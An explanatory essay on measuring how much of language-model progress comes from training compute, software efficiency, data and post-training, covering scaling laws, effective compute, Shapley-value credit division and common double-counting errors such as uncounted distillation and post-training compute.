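# How much of AI progress comes from compute, algorithms, data and post-training

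## The inputs to a language model and the unit they are compared in

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train the model by running it on text and adjusting the parameters to reduce its errors. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek release new models every few months, and a new model usually scores higher than its predecessor on benchmarks, the standardized tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and other skills that researchers use to compare models.

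Developers rarely change only one thing between releases. The newer model may have had more compute (the arithmetic used to train it), a different internal design, cleaner text to learn from, more practice on problems with known answers, and more time to work before it answers. The question is how much each change contributed when the model's score rises. The answer determines what would happen to progress if growth in compute slowed, because gains from larger training runs would shrink while gains from better methods might not. It also affects how fast other developers can catch up, since copying a method costs far less than buying the hardware for a larger run.

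### How developers build a model

The leading companies publish few details of their training runs. But in *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, documented every stage in the development of one family of models and released the data, code and intermediate versions.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large text collection. The loss is the average error of these predictions, and a procedure called the optimizer repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce it. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters. Its main pretraining run covered 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 45 days, the first nine and a half on 512 graphics processors and the rest on 1,024.

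Before such a run begins, the developer chooses the optimizer and the architecture, meaning the arrangement of computations inside the model. Both affect how much the model learns per unit of compute. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes recent examples. The larger of its two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek also adopted a newer optimizer, Muon, which it says made training faster and more stable, and redesigned attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier parts of the text. When answering with a million tokens of preceding text, the new model needs 27 percent as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek-V3.2. Because that saving comes when the model is used, a comparison of training compute alone would not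 include it.

Both the quantity and the quality of training data matter. The Olmo team removed duplicate documents and assembled a mix of about 6 trillion tokens from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, favoring better sources. Another developer could use the same compute and the same number of tokens but get a worse model by selecting data less carefully. Some data also takes compute to make. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the environmental impact of Olmo 3, the developers used about 4.9 million GPU-hours to generate synthetic training data. Ettinger and colleagues report that training the 32-billion-parameter reasoning version took 56 days on 1,024 processors, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The chips were of different types, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but generating the data clearly took a lot of compute.

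Post-training covers everything after pretraining, although the boundary is no longer sharp. Some developers add a phase between the two called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as training on data that is more specialized than pretraining text, in amounts smaller than in pretraining but larger than in the stages that follow. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens rich in mathematics, code and question answering. Ettinger and colleagues count this phase as part of building the base model, even though the data included instructions and worked reasoning, which are typical post-training material.

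The model then went through supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example answers, and preference tuning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the patterns behind correct attempts more likely. This stage uses compute both to generate the attempts and to update the parameters. The institute made two versions from the same base, one that answers directly and a reasoning model that first works through a long chain of thought. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days, including time spent repeating stages with different settings. For V4, DeepSeek instead trained separate specialists for mathematics, coding and other areas and then combined them through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of stronger ones.

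Inference compute is the compute that a finished model uses to answer. A reasoning model can use far more of it by producing a longer chain of thought, so a single trained model can have several scores on the same test. In DeepSeek's own evaluations, the smaller V4 model, with 13 billion parameters active per token, came close to the larger one on reasoning tasks when it had a larger thinking budget, but it stayed behind on tests of knowledge.

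### Counting compute and predicting the loss

Pretraining compute is the easiest input to measure, because it follows approximately from two numbers that many developers publish. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted the operations. To predict one token, a model with N parameters performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers. Working backward through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, 4N. Over D training tokens the total compute C is therefore

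C ≈ 6ND

For the larger Olmo 3 model, the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens. Taking N as the 49 billion parameters active per token, the formula gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly nine times as much. Both figures are approximations. Kaplan and colleagues left out a term that grows with the length of the preceding text because it was small in the models they studied, and the formula does not cover reinforcement learning or the production of synthetic data.

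Scaling laws describe how far a given N and D bring down the loss. Researchers obtain them by fitting formulas to many training runs. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes and proposed

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss at the end of pretraining. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because natural text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. A larger model shrinks only the second term and more tokens shrink only the third, so a developer with a fixed budget has to balance model size against the number of training tokens.

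Researchers have disagreed about how to divide compute between model size and training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised using ten times more compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the difference to the fixed training schedule of the earlier experiments, which understated how well models do with fewer tokens. To test their conclusion, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks, mainly because its developers divided the compute differently.

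*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting rule of thumb as about 20 training tokens per parameter. The larger version of Olmo 3 used about 170. The rule minimizes the loss for a fixed training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run, even though this looks wasteful if only training compute is counted.

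The loss also doesn't fully measure how useful a model is. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, lists improvements that help with next-token prediction, including a better architecture, optimizer and ratio of data to parameters. Reinforcement learning, a longer context or better software around the model can raise scores on practical tasks without changing the loss.

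### Effective compute and the compute-equivalent gain

A lower loss, a higher score in mathematics and greater skill with a web browser have no common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes training compute as that unit. Its measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which the old method's training compute would have to grow to match the new method's result. Researchers measure the performance of the old and new methods with the same training compute, C. They then estimate C′, the compute the old method would have needed to match the better result, and the gain is C′/C. The old method must use its compute well at both C and C′. Otherwise the gain would include the benefit of fixing a badly balanced baseline, such as a model with too many parameters for the number of tokens it was trained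 on.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the training method over some reference model or date. If a new optimizer reaches the same loss as the old one with half the compute, its compute-equivalent gain is 2. If the developer also trains with ten times as much compute, the new run has 20 times the effective compute of the old one. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, observed in computer vision that gains from hardware and from algorithms multiply. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, put the same idea into the loss formula for language models, where a better method works as though N, D or both were larger than they are.

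The literature usually calls such gains "algorithmic progress", a name that the research institute Epoch AI considers something of a misnomer. Its page tracking these trends, *AI software progress*, includes better data along with better algorithms and training techniques. "Software efficiency" is a clearer term for everything that lowers the training compute needed for a given capability. "Algorithmic efficiency" then means the part that comes from architecture, optimizer and training procedure, but not from data.

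Researchers can count compute, but they cannot measure software efficiency directly, so they usually infer it from the improvement that additional compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate total factor productivity, the growth in output that remains after they account for labor and capital. Both estimates wrongly include the effects of anything the researcher failed to count.

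Data fits the scheme less well than an optimizer does. A better filter for web pages is code that improves later runs, much as a better optimizer would. But companies also buy data and pay people to build practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Redwood Research notes that a company can accumulate such data by spending money, as it does with hardware, and that the data does not act as a multiplier on training compute.

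Effective compute also loses information by reducing everything to one number. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, allows for software to advance faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at reaching new ones. Distillation, for example, can bring a smaller training run close to the level of the largest existing model, but Epoch AI observes that it does not help a developer with only as much compute as that model used to go beyond it. Davidson and colleagues caution that a method that matches five times the compute on one benchmark is not necessarily as useful overall as five times the compute, because learning to use a calculator helps with a narrow set of tasks while more pretraining tends to help with most of them. Some methods also help more in larger runs, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025)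 writes the gain as a function of compute.

### Why the comparison uses logarithms

Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls as a power of compute. With their fitted exponent of about 0.05, a tenfold increase in well-used compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent. This holds from 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP and from 10²² to 10²³, though the second step takes a hundred times as much compute. The pattern cannot continue indefinitely because the loss cannot fall below E, the irreducible loss, but over the range that matters, multiplying compute by the same factor brings roughly the same improvement. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes the same assumption about test scores, treating capability as a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of training compute, with new methods shifting the line.

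The usual unit on this scale is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. In the example above, the tenfold increase in compute is one OOM and the optimizer's twofold gain is about 0.3, so effective compute has grown by about 1.3 OOMs. Compute accounts for 77 percent of that growth and the optimizer for 23 percent.

If contributions were measured by subtraction, they would depend on the order in which the inputs were added. If the developer adds the compute first, effective compute rises from 1 to 10, and the optimizer then raises it from 10 to 20, which is more than half of the total increase of 19. If the developer adds the optimizer first, it raises effective compute from 1 to 2, which is only a nineteenth of the total increase. Logarithms remove this dependence on order, but only if the optimizer's gain is 2 at both sizes of run. If the gain is larger on the larger run, the order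 matters again, and researchers need a further rule for dividing the credit, such as the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over all possible orders.

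## Ways of dividing credit when inputs interact

The optimizer in the last example doubled the value of compute in small and large runs alike. Other improvements are less regular. Suppose a developer replaces an old model with a new one that had ten times as much training compute and a better post-training procedure, and suppose the procedure helps a large model much more than a small one. The developer also trains the two models in between, each with only one of the changes. The scores, all hypothetical, are:

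| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 40 | 42 |
| Ten times the compute | 50 | 70 |

The score rose 30 points, from 40 to 70. Researchers have four main rules for dividing such a rise among the inputs, and compute gets 10 to 28 of the points depending on the rule.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest rule credits each input with the gain from changing it alone, starting from the old model. More compute adds 10 points by itself, and better post-training adds 2. A developer could observe both gains, but they add up to only 12 of the 30 points gained in total. The other 18 are the interaction, the gain that appears only when both inputs change.

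A researcher can also start from the new model and remove one input, which is called an ablation. Without the extra compute, the new model's score falls from 70 to 42, so compute gets credit for 28 points. Without the better post-training, it falls to 50, so post-training gets credit for 20. The two credits add up to 48 points, more than the whole rise, because both include the interaction.

Individual gains also overshoot the total in real experiments. Gundlach and colleagues measured the gains from individual improvements between the LSTM, an older type of language model, and the transformer, the architecture of nearly all current ones. The individual gains multiplied to 21.7 times the efficiency of the LSTM, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient. The team therefore scaled its total down and kept each improvement's share of the logarithm the same. This kind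 of proportional correction makes the figures add up, but they still depend on the starting point. In the worked example, it turns the ablation figures of 28 points for compute and 20 for post-training into 17.5 and 12.5, but it turns the one-at-a-time gains of 10 and 2 into 25 and 5.

Another way to reach the right total is to add the inputs in sequence, which credits the whole interaction to whichever input comes last. If compute comes first, it gets 10 points and post-training gets 20. If post-training comes first, it gets 2 points and compute gets 28.

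### Splitting the logarithm of effective compute

The logarithmic split first converts the improvement in methods into an equivalent increase in compute. In the example, the researcher estimates how much compute the old recipe would have needed to score 70. The old recipe gained 10 points from a tenfold increase in compute. If every further tenfold increase adds another 10, it needs a thousand times its original compute. Effective compute has then grown by three orders of magnitude, one from physical compute and two from post-training, so compute's share is a third, or 10 of the 30 points.

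The researcher could just as well use the new recipe as the measure. With the new post-training, a tenfold increase in compute adds 28 points, so the 30-point rise is worth about 1.07 OOMs. Physical compute still supplied one OOM, but its share is now 93 percent, or 28 points. The two reference recipes give the same two answers as adding the inputs in either order, so the split now depends on the choice of recipe instead of the choice of order.

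Gundlach and colleagues show how much a measured efficiency gain can depend on the baseline. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against the LSTM, but the same models' gain stays at about a factor of 2 when measured against ordinary transformers, which use all their parameters for every token.

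The answer also depends on the score at which the researcher compares the recipes. To reach 42 in the worked example, the old recipe needs about 1.6 times its original compute, so the new post-training has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.6. At a score of 70, the gain is 100. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found the same sensitivity in data on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification. The compute needed halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy, but every 0.67 months, or about 20 days, for 88 percent. Early designs can reach an easy target with somewhat more compute, but a hard target may be out of their reach with almost any amount of compute.

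*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes an extreme case in which the gain from better algorithms depends on scale. Better algorithms multiply the value of compute only while there is enough compute to use them, so with training compute T, capability can never exceed T². Suppose that algorithms and compute both rise from 1 to 10. Capability rises a hundredfold, and the logarithmic split credits each with one order of magnitude. But if compute had stayed at 1, the better algorithms would have brought no gain. An even split in the past is therefore no evidence that progress would continue at half speed without more compute.

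### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in game theory in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players. *Decomposition procedures for distributional analysis* (Shorrocks, 2013) adapted it to the study of inequality by treating each input as a player and the outcome as the proceeds. An input's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across every order in which the inputs can be introduced. With two inputs there are two orders. Compute adds 10 points in one and 28 in the other, so its Shapley value is 19. Post-training adds 20 and 2, so its value is 11, and the two values sum to 30.

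For n inputs, the value of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [k!(n − k − 1)!/n!] × [v(S and j) − v(S)]

Here S is a set of inputs that does not include j, k is the number of inputs in S, and the sum runs over all such sets. The term v(S) is the score of a model with the new version of every input in S and the old version of the rest. The second bracket is what j adds once the inputs in S are in place. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. In the example, when j is compute, S can only be the empty set or the set containing only post-training, and each has a weight of one half.

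Audoly, McGee and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition*, list four properties that only this formula has in combination. The contributions sum to the total. They do not depend on the order of the inputs. An input that never affects the outcome gets zero. If the outcome is a weighted sum of several outcomes, each input's contribution is the same weighted sum of its contributions to those outcomes. The paper also works through a formula with a term that multiplies two inputs, and each of the two gets half of that term. In the example, compute likewise gets its own 10 points plus half of the 18-point interaction, and post-training gets its own 2 plus the other half.

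Credit no longer depends on the order, but it still depends on how the inputs are divided up. Suppose the new post-training has two parts, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and neither has any effect without the other. The four scores in the table are unchanged, but there are now three inputs and six orders. Compute comes last in two of the orders and adds 28 points each time. In the other four, at least one part of post-training is still missing when compute is added, so compute adds only 10. Its average falls to 16 points, and the two parts of post-training get 7 each.

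Splitting post-training into nine parts that work only together would lower compute's value to 11.8. Splitting compute instead into two such parts, a larger model and more training tokens, would raise its total to 22. A researcher could therefore greatly raise or lower compute's value just by describing one input in more detail than the other.

Economists deal with this by grouping inputs. The Owen value, an extension of the Shapley value, considers only the orders in which the members of a group arrive one after another. If the two parts of post-training form a group, compute's credit returns to 19 and each part gets 5.5. *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model* (2024) proposes a group version of the Shapley value for studying hypothetical outcomes in economic models.

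Researchers still have to choose how to group the inputs, and they have done so differently in published studies of AI. Erdil and Besiroglu treat compute, the number of training images and algorithms as three separate inputs. Ho and colleagues use four inputs: the number of parameters, the number of training tokens, and the efficiency with which models use each. They then add the first two together as compute scaling. More training data therefore counts toward compute in Ho and colleagues' study of language models but not in Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers, so the two compute shares do not measure the same thing.

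### Where the missing scores come from

In the example, the developer trained both intermediate models. Companies rarely do this, and almost never at full size, so researchers have to get the missing scores some other way. Changing one input at a time requires one intermediate model per input. Shapley values require a score for every combination, which means 8 models for three inputs and 1,024 for ten. The logarithmic split also depends on a missing score. It uses the growth in physical compute and a compute-equivalent gain, and the gain in the example depended on what the old recipe would have scored with a thousand times its compute, which nobody had tested.

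One way to get the scores is by experiment, which is usually affordable only with small models. The transformers in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments had between about 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, compared with 32 billion in the larger Olmo 3 model. Experiments have the great advantage of letting researchers control what differs between two runs, but an interaction with scale may not show up in small models. In the worked example, a researcher with only the old compute would see the new post-training add 2 points and might well discard it. Gundlach and colleagues tried to address this by measuring how the gains changed over the range they could afford and extrapolating to larger runs.

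The alternative is to fit a formula to existing models. Erdil and Besiroglu predict an image classifier's accuracy from its training compute, number of training images and year of publication, using the year as a proxy for algorithm quality. The formula can then predict the score of a model that nobody trained, such as one with the compute of 2012 and the algorithms of 2022. Ho and colleagues do the same for language models. Both studies use Shapley values to divide the change in score that the formula predicts, which can differ from the change in the real models' scores.

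A fitted formula is least reliable for the combinations these rules need most. Ho and colleagues note that larger budgets and better algorithms tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Their data contain few models that combine recent methods with very little compute, or old methods with a great deal. A formula will also score impossible combinations, such as Erdil and Besiroglu's example of a model that trains on far more images than it performs operations. Similarly, if a new post-training procedure uses more compute than the entire old training run, no developer could build a model with the new post-training and the old compute.

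Neither experiments nor formulas resolve how growth in compute affected which algorithms researchers developed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have developed methods suited to large runs because compute was growing. If compute had stayed constant, they might have worked on methods that did more for small runs. Training today's methods with the amount of compute available in the past would then understate what algorithms could have contributed without growth in compute.

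### Dividing a change and dividing a variance

The rules so far divide the change from one model to another, but some published Shapley shares divide the variance in scores across a collection of models. The researcher fits a regression that predicts scores from several variables and calculates R², the fraction of the variance in scores that the regression accounts for. A variable's Shapley value is the average increase in R² from adding it, over all orders in which the variables can be added. According to *Group Shapley Value and Counterfactual Simulations in a Structural Model*, this has been the main use of the method in applied economics since Shorrocks popularized it.

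An input can be responsible for much of the progress over time and still have a variance share of zero if every model has it. Suppose ten developers release models this year, all with the new post-training from the example, and their compute ranges from the old amount to ten times as much. The scores run from 42 to 70. Compute accounts for all of the variation and post-training for none, but the best model would score 20 points lower without the new post-training.

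Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, calculated both kinds of share from the same data. Training compute accounted for 32 percent of the variation in scores among 809 models, but for more than the entire improvement from the best early model to the best late one. The shares differ because many of the 809 models differ mainly in their developer or fine-tuning, whereas the two leading models differed in compute by a factor of about 5,000. Compute's contribution can exceed the total improvement because another contribution was negative. Audoly and colleagues warn that proportions become misleading in such cases.

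For the change between the two leading models, Mertens and colleagues did not need to average over orders, because their regression adds up the effects of compute, release period and developer, and a sum is the same in any order. The effects are measured on the log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones). This works only because the regression assumes that the effects do not interact. In the worked example they still interact after conversion to log-odds, since ten times the compute adds 0.41 with the old post-training and 1.17 with the new. A regression without interactions would give a single figure for compute that was wrong for both recipes.

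### Whether the average is useful

Shapley values are useful for a historical account because the shares sum to the total and nobody can favor an input by choosing a convenient order. Erdil and Besiroglu used them because their formula is nonlinear, so they could not get the shares directly from its coefficients. Averaging over the orders is a sensible way to describe in one number how much an input mattered when there is no reason to prefer one order to another.

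The objection is that developers do not add inputs in random order, and no decision depends on the average. Ten times the compute adds 10 points with the old post-training and 28 with the new, but no recipe in the example gives the average of 19. A developer considering a larger run with the old recipe needs the figure of 10. A competitor that can copy the post-training but cannot buy the hardware needs to know that it will gain 2 points. Someone who wants to know how the new model would have scored without the extra compute needs the drop from 70 to 42. Each of these figures comes from changing one input from a specified starting point.

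Splitting the interaction equally is also a convention, because the scores don't determine how to divide the 18 points. Most of them could go to compute, since the new post-training achieves little here without the extra compute. But there is an equally good reason to favor post-training, since the extra compute adds 28 points with the new post-training and only 10 without it.

The objection is sound where there is a decision to make, and in a historical account a Shapley value is more informative next to the figures it averages. Audoly and colleagues praise an economics study by Nakajima and Telyukova for reporting its results under several orders. In the worked example, the range from 10 to 28 shows that compute's share depends heavily on the accounting rule, which the figure of 19 alone would hide. If the new model had scored 52 instead of 70, the inputs would not interact, and compute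 would get 10 of the 12 points under every one of these rules, whatever the order of the inputs.

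## Gains that are easily counted twice

All the rules for dividing credit start from a list of inputs and their amounts. For most released models, researchers can estimate the compute used in the main training run and little else. They infer software efficiency from the part of the improvement that the counted compute does not explain, so any compute they leave out is counted as a gain in software efficiency.

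Suppose the old recipe would need 100 times its original compute to match a new model, and a researcher estimates that the new model's training used 10 times as much compute as the old model's. The researcher would calculate a software gain of 100/10, or 10. If the developer used the same amount of compute again on a stage that the researcher missed, compute grew 20-fold and the software gain was only 5. On a logarithmic scale, software's share of the progress falls from 50 percent to 35 percent. The error would cancel if the researcher had missed the same proportion of the old model's compute, so omissions distort a trend mainly when the missed proportion grows from one model to the next.

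A residual can also contain differences that are not progress. Epoch AI gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. The two companies probably had training recipes of different quality at the same time. If the gap instead came from one month of software progress, efficiency would grow at that rate by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

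### Distillation and synthetic data

In strict distillation, a student model learns to match the probabilities a teacher model assigns to each possible next token. In the looser sense, the student trains on text the teacher generated, which is one kind of synthetic data. In both cases the student benefits from the teacher's training, but Epoch AI notes that analysts typically count only the student's compute.

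One example is DistilBERT, a small model that the company Hugging Face trained to imitate Google's BERT. By Epoch AI's account, DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capability with 3 percent of its training compute. That looks like a 33-fold gain in efficiency only if BERT's own training is left out. The two training runs together took 103 percent of BERT's compute and produced a slightly weaker model.

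The 3 percent figure seems to be wrong. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh, Debut and colleagues, 2019) reports training on eight V100 processors for about 90 hours, or 720 GPU-hours. It compares this only with RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, which took 1,024 V100s for a day, or 24,576 GPU-hours. DistilBERT's total is 2.9 percent of RoBERTa's. For BERT, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) cites a run in which NVIDIA trained a version of the model on 64 V100s in 79.2 hours, or about 5,069 GPU-hours. On that basis DistilBERT used about 14 percent of BERT's compute, a 7-fold reduction, not a 33-fold one. The comparison is rough because NVIDIA's run may have differed from Google's in model size and settings.

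The 97 percent is generous too. It is the ratio of the two models' scores on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, where DistilBERT scored 77.0 and BERT scored 79.5. By the same measure, ELMo, an older model that scored 68.7, would have 86 percent of BERT's capability. The compute-equivalent gain should also compare DistilBERT's compute with the compute that ordinary training needs to reach 77.0, which is probably less than BERT used to reach 79.5.

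DistilBERT also started with weights copied from half of BERT's layers. When Sanh and colleagues started from random weights instead, its GLUE score fell by 3.69 points, compared with 2.96 points when they removed the training target based on BERT's predictions. DistilBERT therefore got part of BERT's pretraining directly, through the copied weights.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied when distillation saves compute, using models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. The full cost of distilling one student is approximately

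C ≈ 3F(Nₛ)Dₛ + F(Nₜ)Dₛ + 3F(Nₜ)Dₜ

Here F(N) is the amount of arithmetic a model with N parameters needs to process one token, and training on a token takes about three times as much. Nₛ and Dₛ are the student's parameters and training tokens, and Nₜ and Dₜ are the teacher's. The terms are, in order, the compute for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text and training the teacher. If a teacher already existed, distillation gave a better student than ordinary pretraining up to a level of compute that rose with the student's size. If the teacher's training compute was counted too, ordinary pretraining always gave the better model. The study measured only next-token loss in pretraining, so it does not show what happens when a student learns to reason from a stronger model's worked solutions.

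Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, found that whether distillation saved energy in fine-tuning depended on how much of the process they counted. They distilled a teacher with 32 billion parameters into a student with 1 billion. Training the student used 5.2 kilowatt-hours with distillation and 6.3 without, because the distilled student needed fewer steps. But the whole process, including running the teacher, used 16.9 kilowatt-hours with distillation and 7.0 without, for almost the same quality. They calculate that about ten students of this size would have to share the teacher's outputs for distillation to break even. This estimate excludes the energy used to train the teacher.

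Whether to include the teacher's training therefore depends on the question. A developer without access to a teacher has to count the training of both teacher and student, while one that already has a teacher can count only the student's. A total for the whole industry should include the teacher's training once, not once for every student.

Leaving out teachers' compute also distorts trends. If companies train larger teachers every year, students of a fixed size will improve every year, and an analyst who counts only the students' compute will mistake the effect of larger training runs for steady software progress. But this cannot explain all the measured progress. Epoch AI points out that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data and still found very fast gains.

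Synthetic data raises the same issue even when the student is a large model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with about a sixth as many tokens. Its developers used distillation, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. The saving also leaves out the compute the developers used to generate synthetic data.

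### Better data

Gains from more careful data selection also go into the residual, because they do not change the compute total. Crediting the whole residual to better architectures and optimizers is therefore a mistake.

Gains from better data can be counted twice, once as data and again as software efficiency, and Epoch AI suspects that this overlap is large. Its best guess is that software efficiency grows about tenfold a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. The two models' designs do not look different enough to explain such a gain. Following an argument by the researcher Beren Millidge, Epoch AI attributes most of it to better data, because developers have moved from barely filtered web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Companies also spend heavily on data,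 and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than $1 billion.

This evidence is indirect. Spending on data shows that companies value it, but not how much compute it saves. The million-fold gain is also uncertain. Epoch AI's 80 percent interval runs from 2 to 50 times a year, and six years at 2 times a year would give a factor of only 64. Architectures whose advantage grows with the size of the training run could also explain part of a large gain. Training models with old recipes on new data would directly measure how much of the gain comes from data.

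Analysts can also count data twice. In the formula C ≈ 6ND, more training tokens (D) already mean more compute (C), so an analyst who lists "more data" as a separate gain counts the same tokens again. Gains from data quality can be counted twice too. Suppose the residual is a factor of 6, of which better data contributed a factor of 2 and algorithms a factor of 3. Listing a gain of 6 from algorithms and another 2 from data gives a total of 12 instead of 6.

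### Post-training compute

A benchmark score measures the finished model, but an estimate of its training compute often covers only pretraining. The score then includes the gain from post-training while the estimate omits the compute used to produce it, so the gain seems to have required no extra compute. Epoch AI reports that there is too little public data on post-training compute to work out a trend. Ho and colleagues avoided the problem in their study of language models by considering only pretraining, which leaves out both the compute used in later stages and the resulting gains.

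Leaving out post-training compute did not matter much when post-training used little of it. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, noted that developers generally used much less compute for post-training than for pretraining, but that this might change as they did more reinforcement learning. For the larger Olmo 3 model, leaving out the nine days or so of post-training would understate total compute by a factor of about 1.2. If a successor used as much compute for post-training as for everything before it, its total would be understated by a factor of 2, and the measured software gain between the two models would be about 1.7 times too large.

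The error usually overstates software progress, but it can understate that progress when the uncounted compute belongs to the older model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its reasoning model R1. Its speculative estimate for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, is 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which assumes that o1's post-training used relatively little compute. If post-training used much more, o1 took more than ten times as much compute as R1, and the comparison understates DeepSeek's gain in efficiency.

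### Compute spent on each answer

Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models were roughly ten times as efficient in training compute as their predecessors on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate leaves out the cost of the extra tokens that users of reasoning models pay for in every answer.

Longer thinking can take a lot of compute. A model with 49 billion active parameters, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, needs about 10¹¹ FLOP to produce a token, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A billion such answers take about 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly as much as the whole pretraining run of the larger Olmo 3 model. A developer can compare two models fairly by testing both with the same inference compute, or by reporting their scores at several levels of it. An analyst who credits the full tenfold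 gain to training and then adds a separate gain for longer thinking counts the longer thinking twice.

### Compute spent on experiments

Developers use compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods. An accounting based on final training runs counts the benefit of those methods as software efficiency but leaves out the compute used for the experiments. The compute-equivalent gain is still correct, because it describes only the final run. But an analyst could mistakenly conclude that algorithms drive progress independently of compute, and that progress would continue at the same rate if companies could not buy more chips.

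Barnett cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute behind the experiments in the original papers. The transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight processors, less than a ten-thousandth of the compute used to pretrain the larger Olmo 3 model. Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible amount, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. Among the rest, compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year. Computing performance per dollar grew by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so cheaper hardware does not account for the increase.

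Barnett calculated that about half of the innovations could have been developed with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a small model by current standards. He concluded that limits on compute alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But his figures are lower bounds on the compute researchers used, because they leave out failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale and the earlier research each paper built on.

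Epoch AI finds, however, that AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on experiments. Even MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less compute than the leading American companies, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Both findings can be true if a published method takes little compute to demonstrate, but a company has to test many ideas, often at large scale, to find the few that work. In that case, the small experiments in published papers are weak evidence of how fast progress would be without growth in compute.

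If the compute used for experiments were added to a model's training compute, the first company to use a new method would appear less efficient than a competitor that copied it, even if their final runs were identical. Counting research compute separately avoids this.

### Falling prices

The price of using a model depends on the arithmetic per token, the cost of that arithmetic and the developer's markup. Suppose the price for a given level of performance falls from $10 to $1 per million tokens over three years. If the cost per operation falls by a factor of 1.3 each year, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 2.2 of the decline. If the developer also cuts its price from 2.5 times its cost to 1.25 times, the lower markup accounts for a factor of 2. The remaining factor of about 2.3 comes from using less arithmetic per token. Attributing the whole price decline to software would therefore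 overstate software progress more than fourfold. A rising markup would hide some of the efficiency gains.

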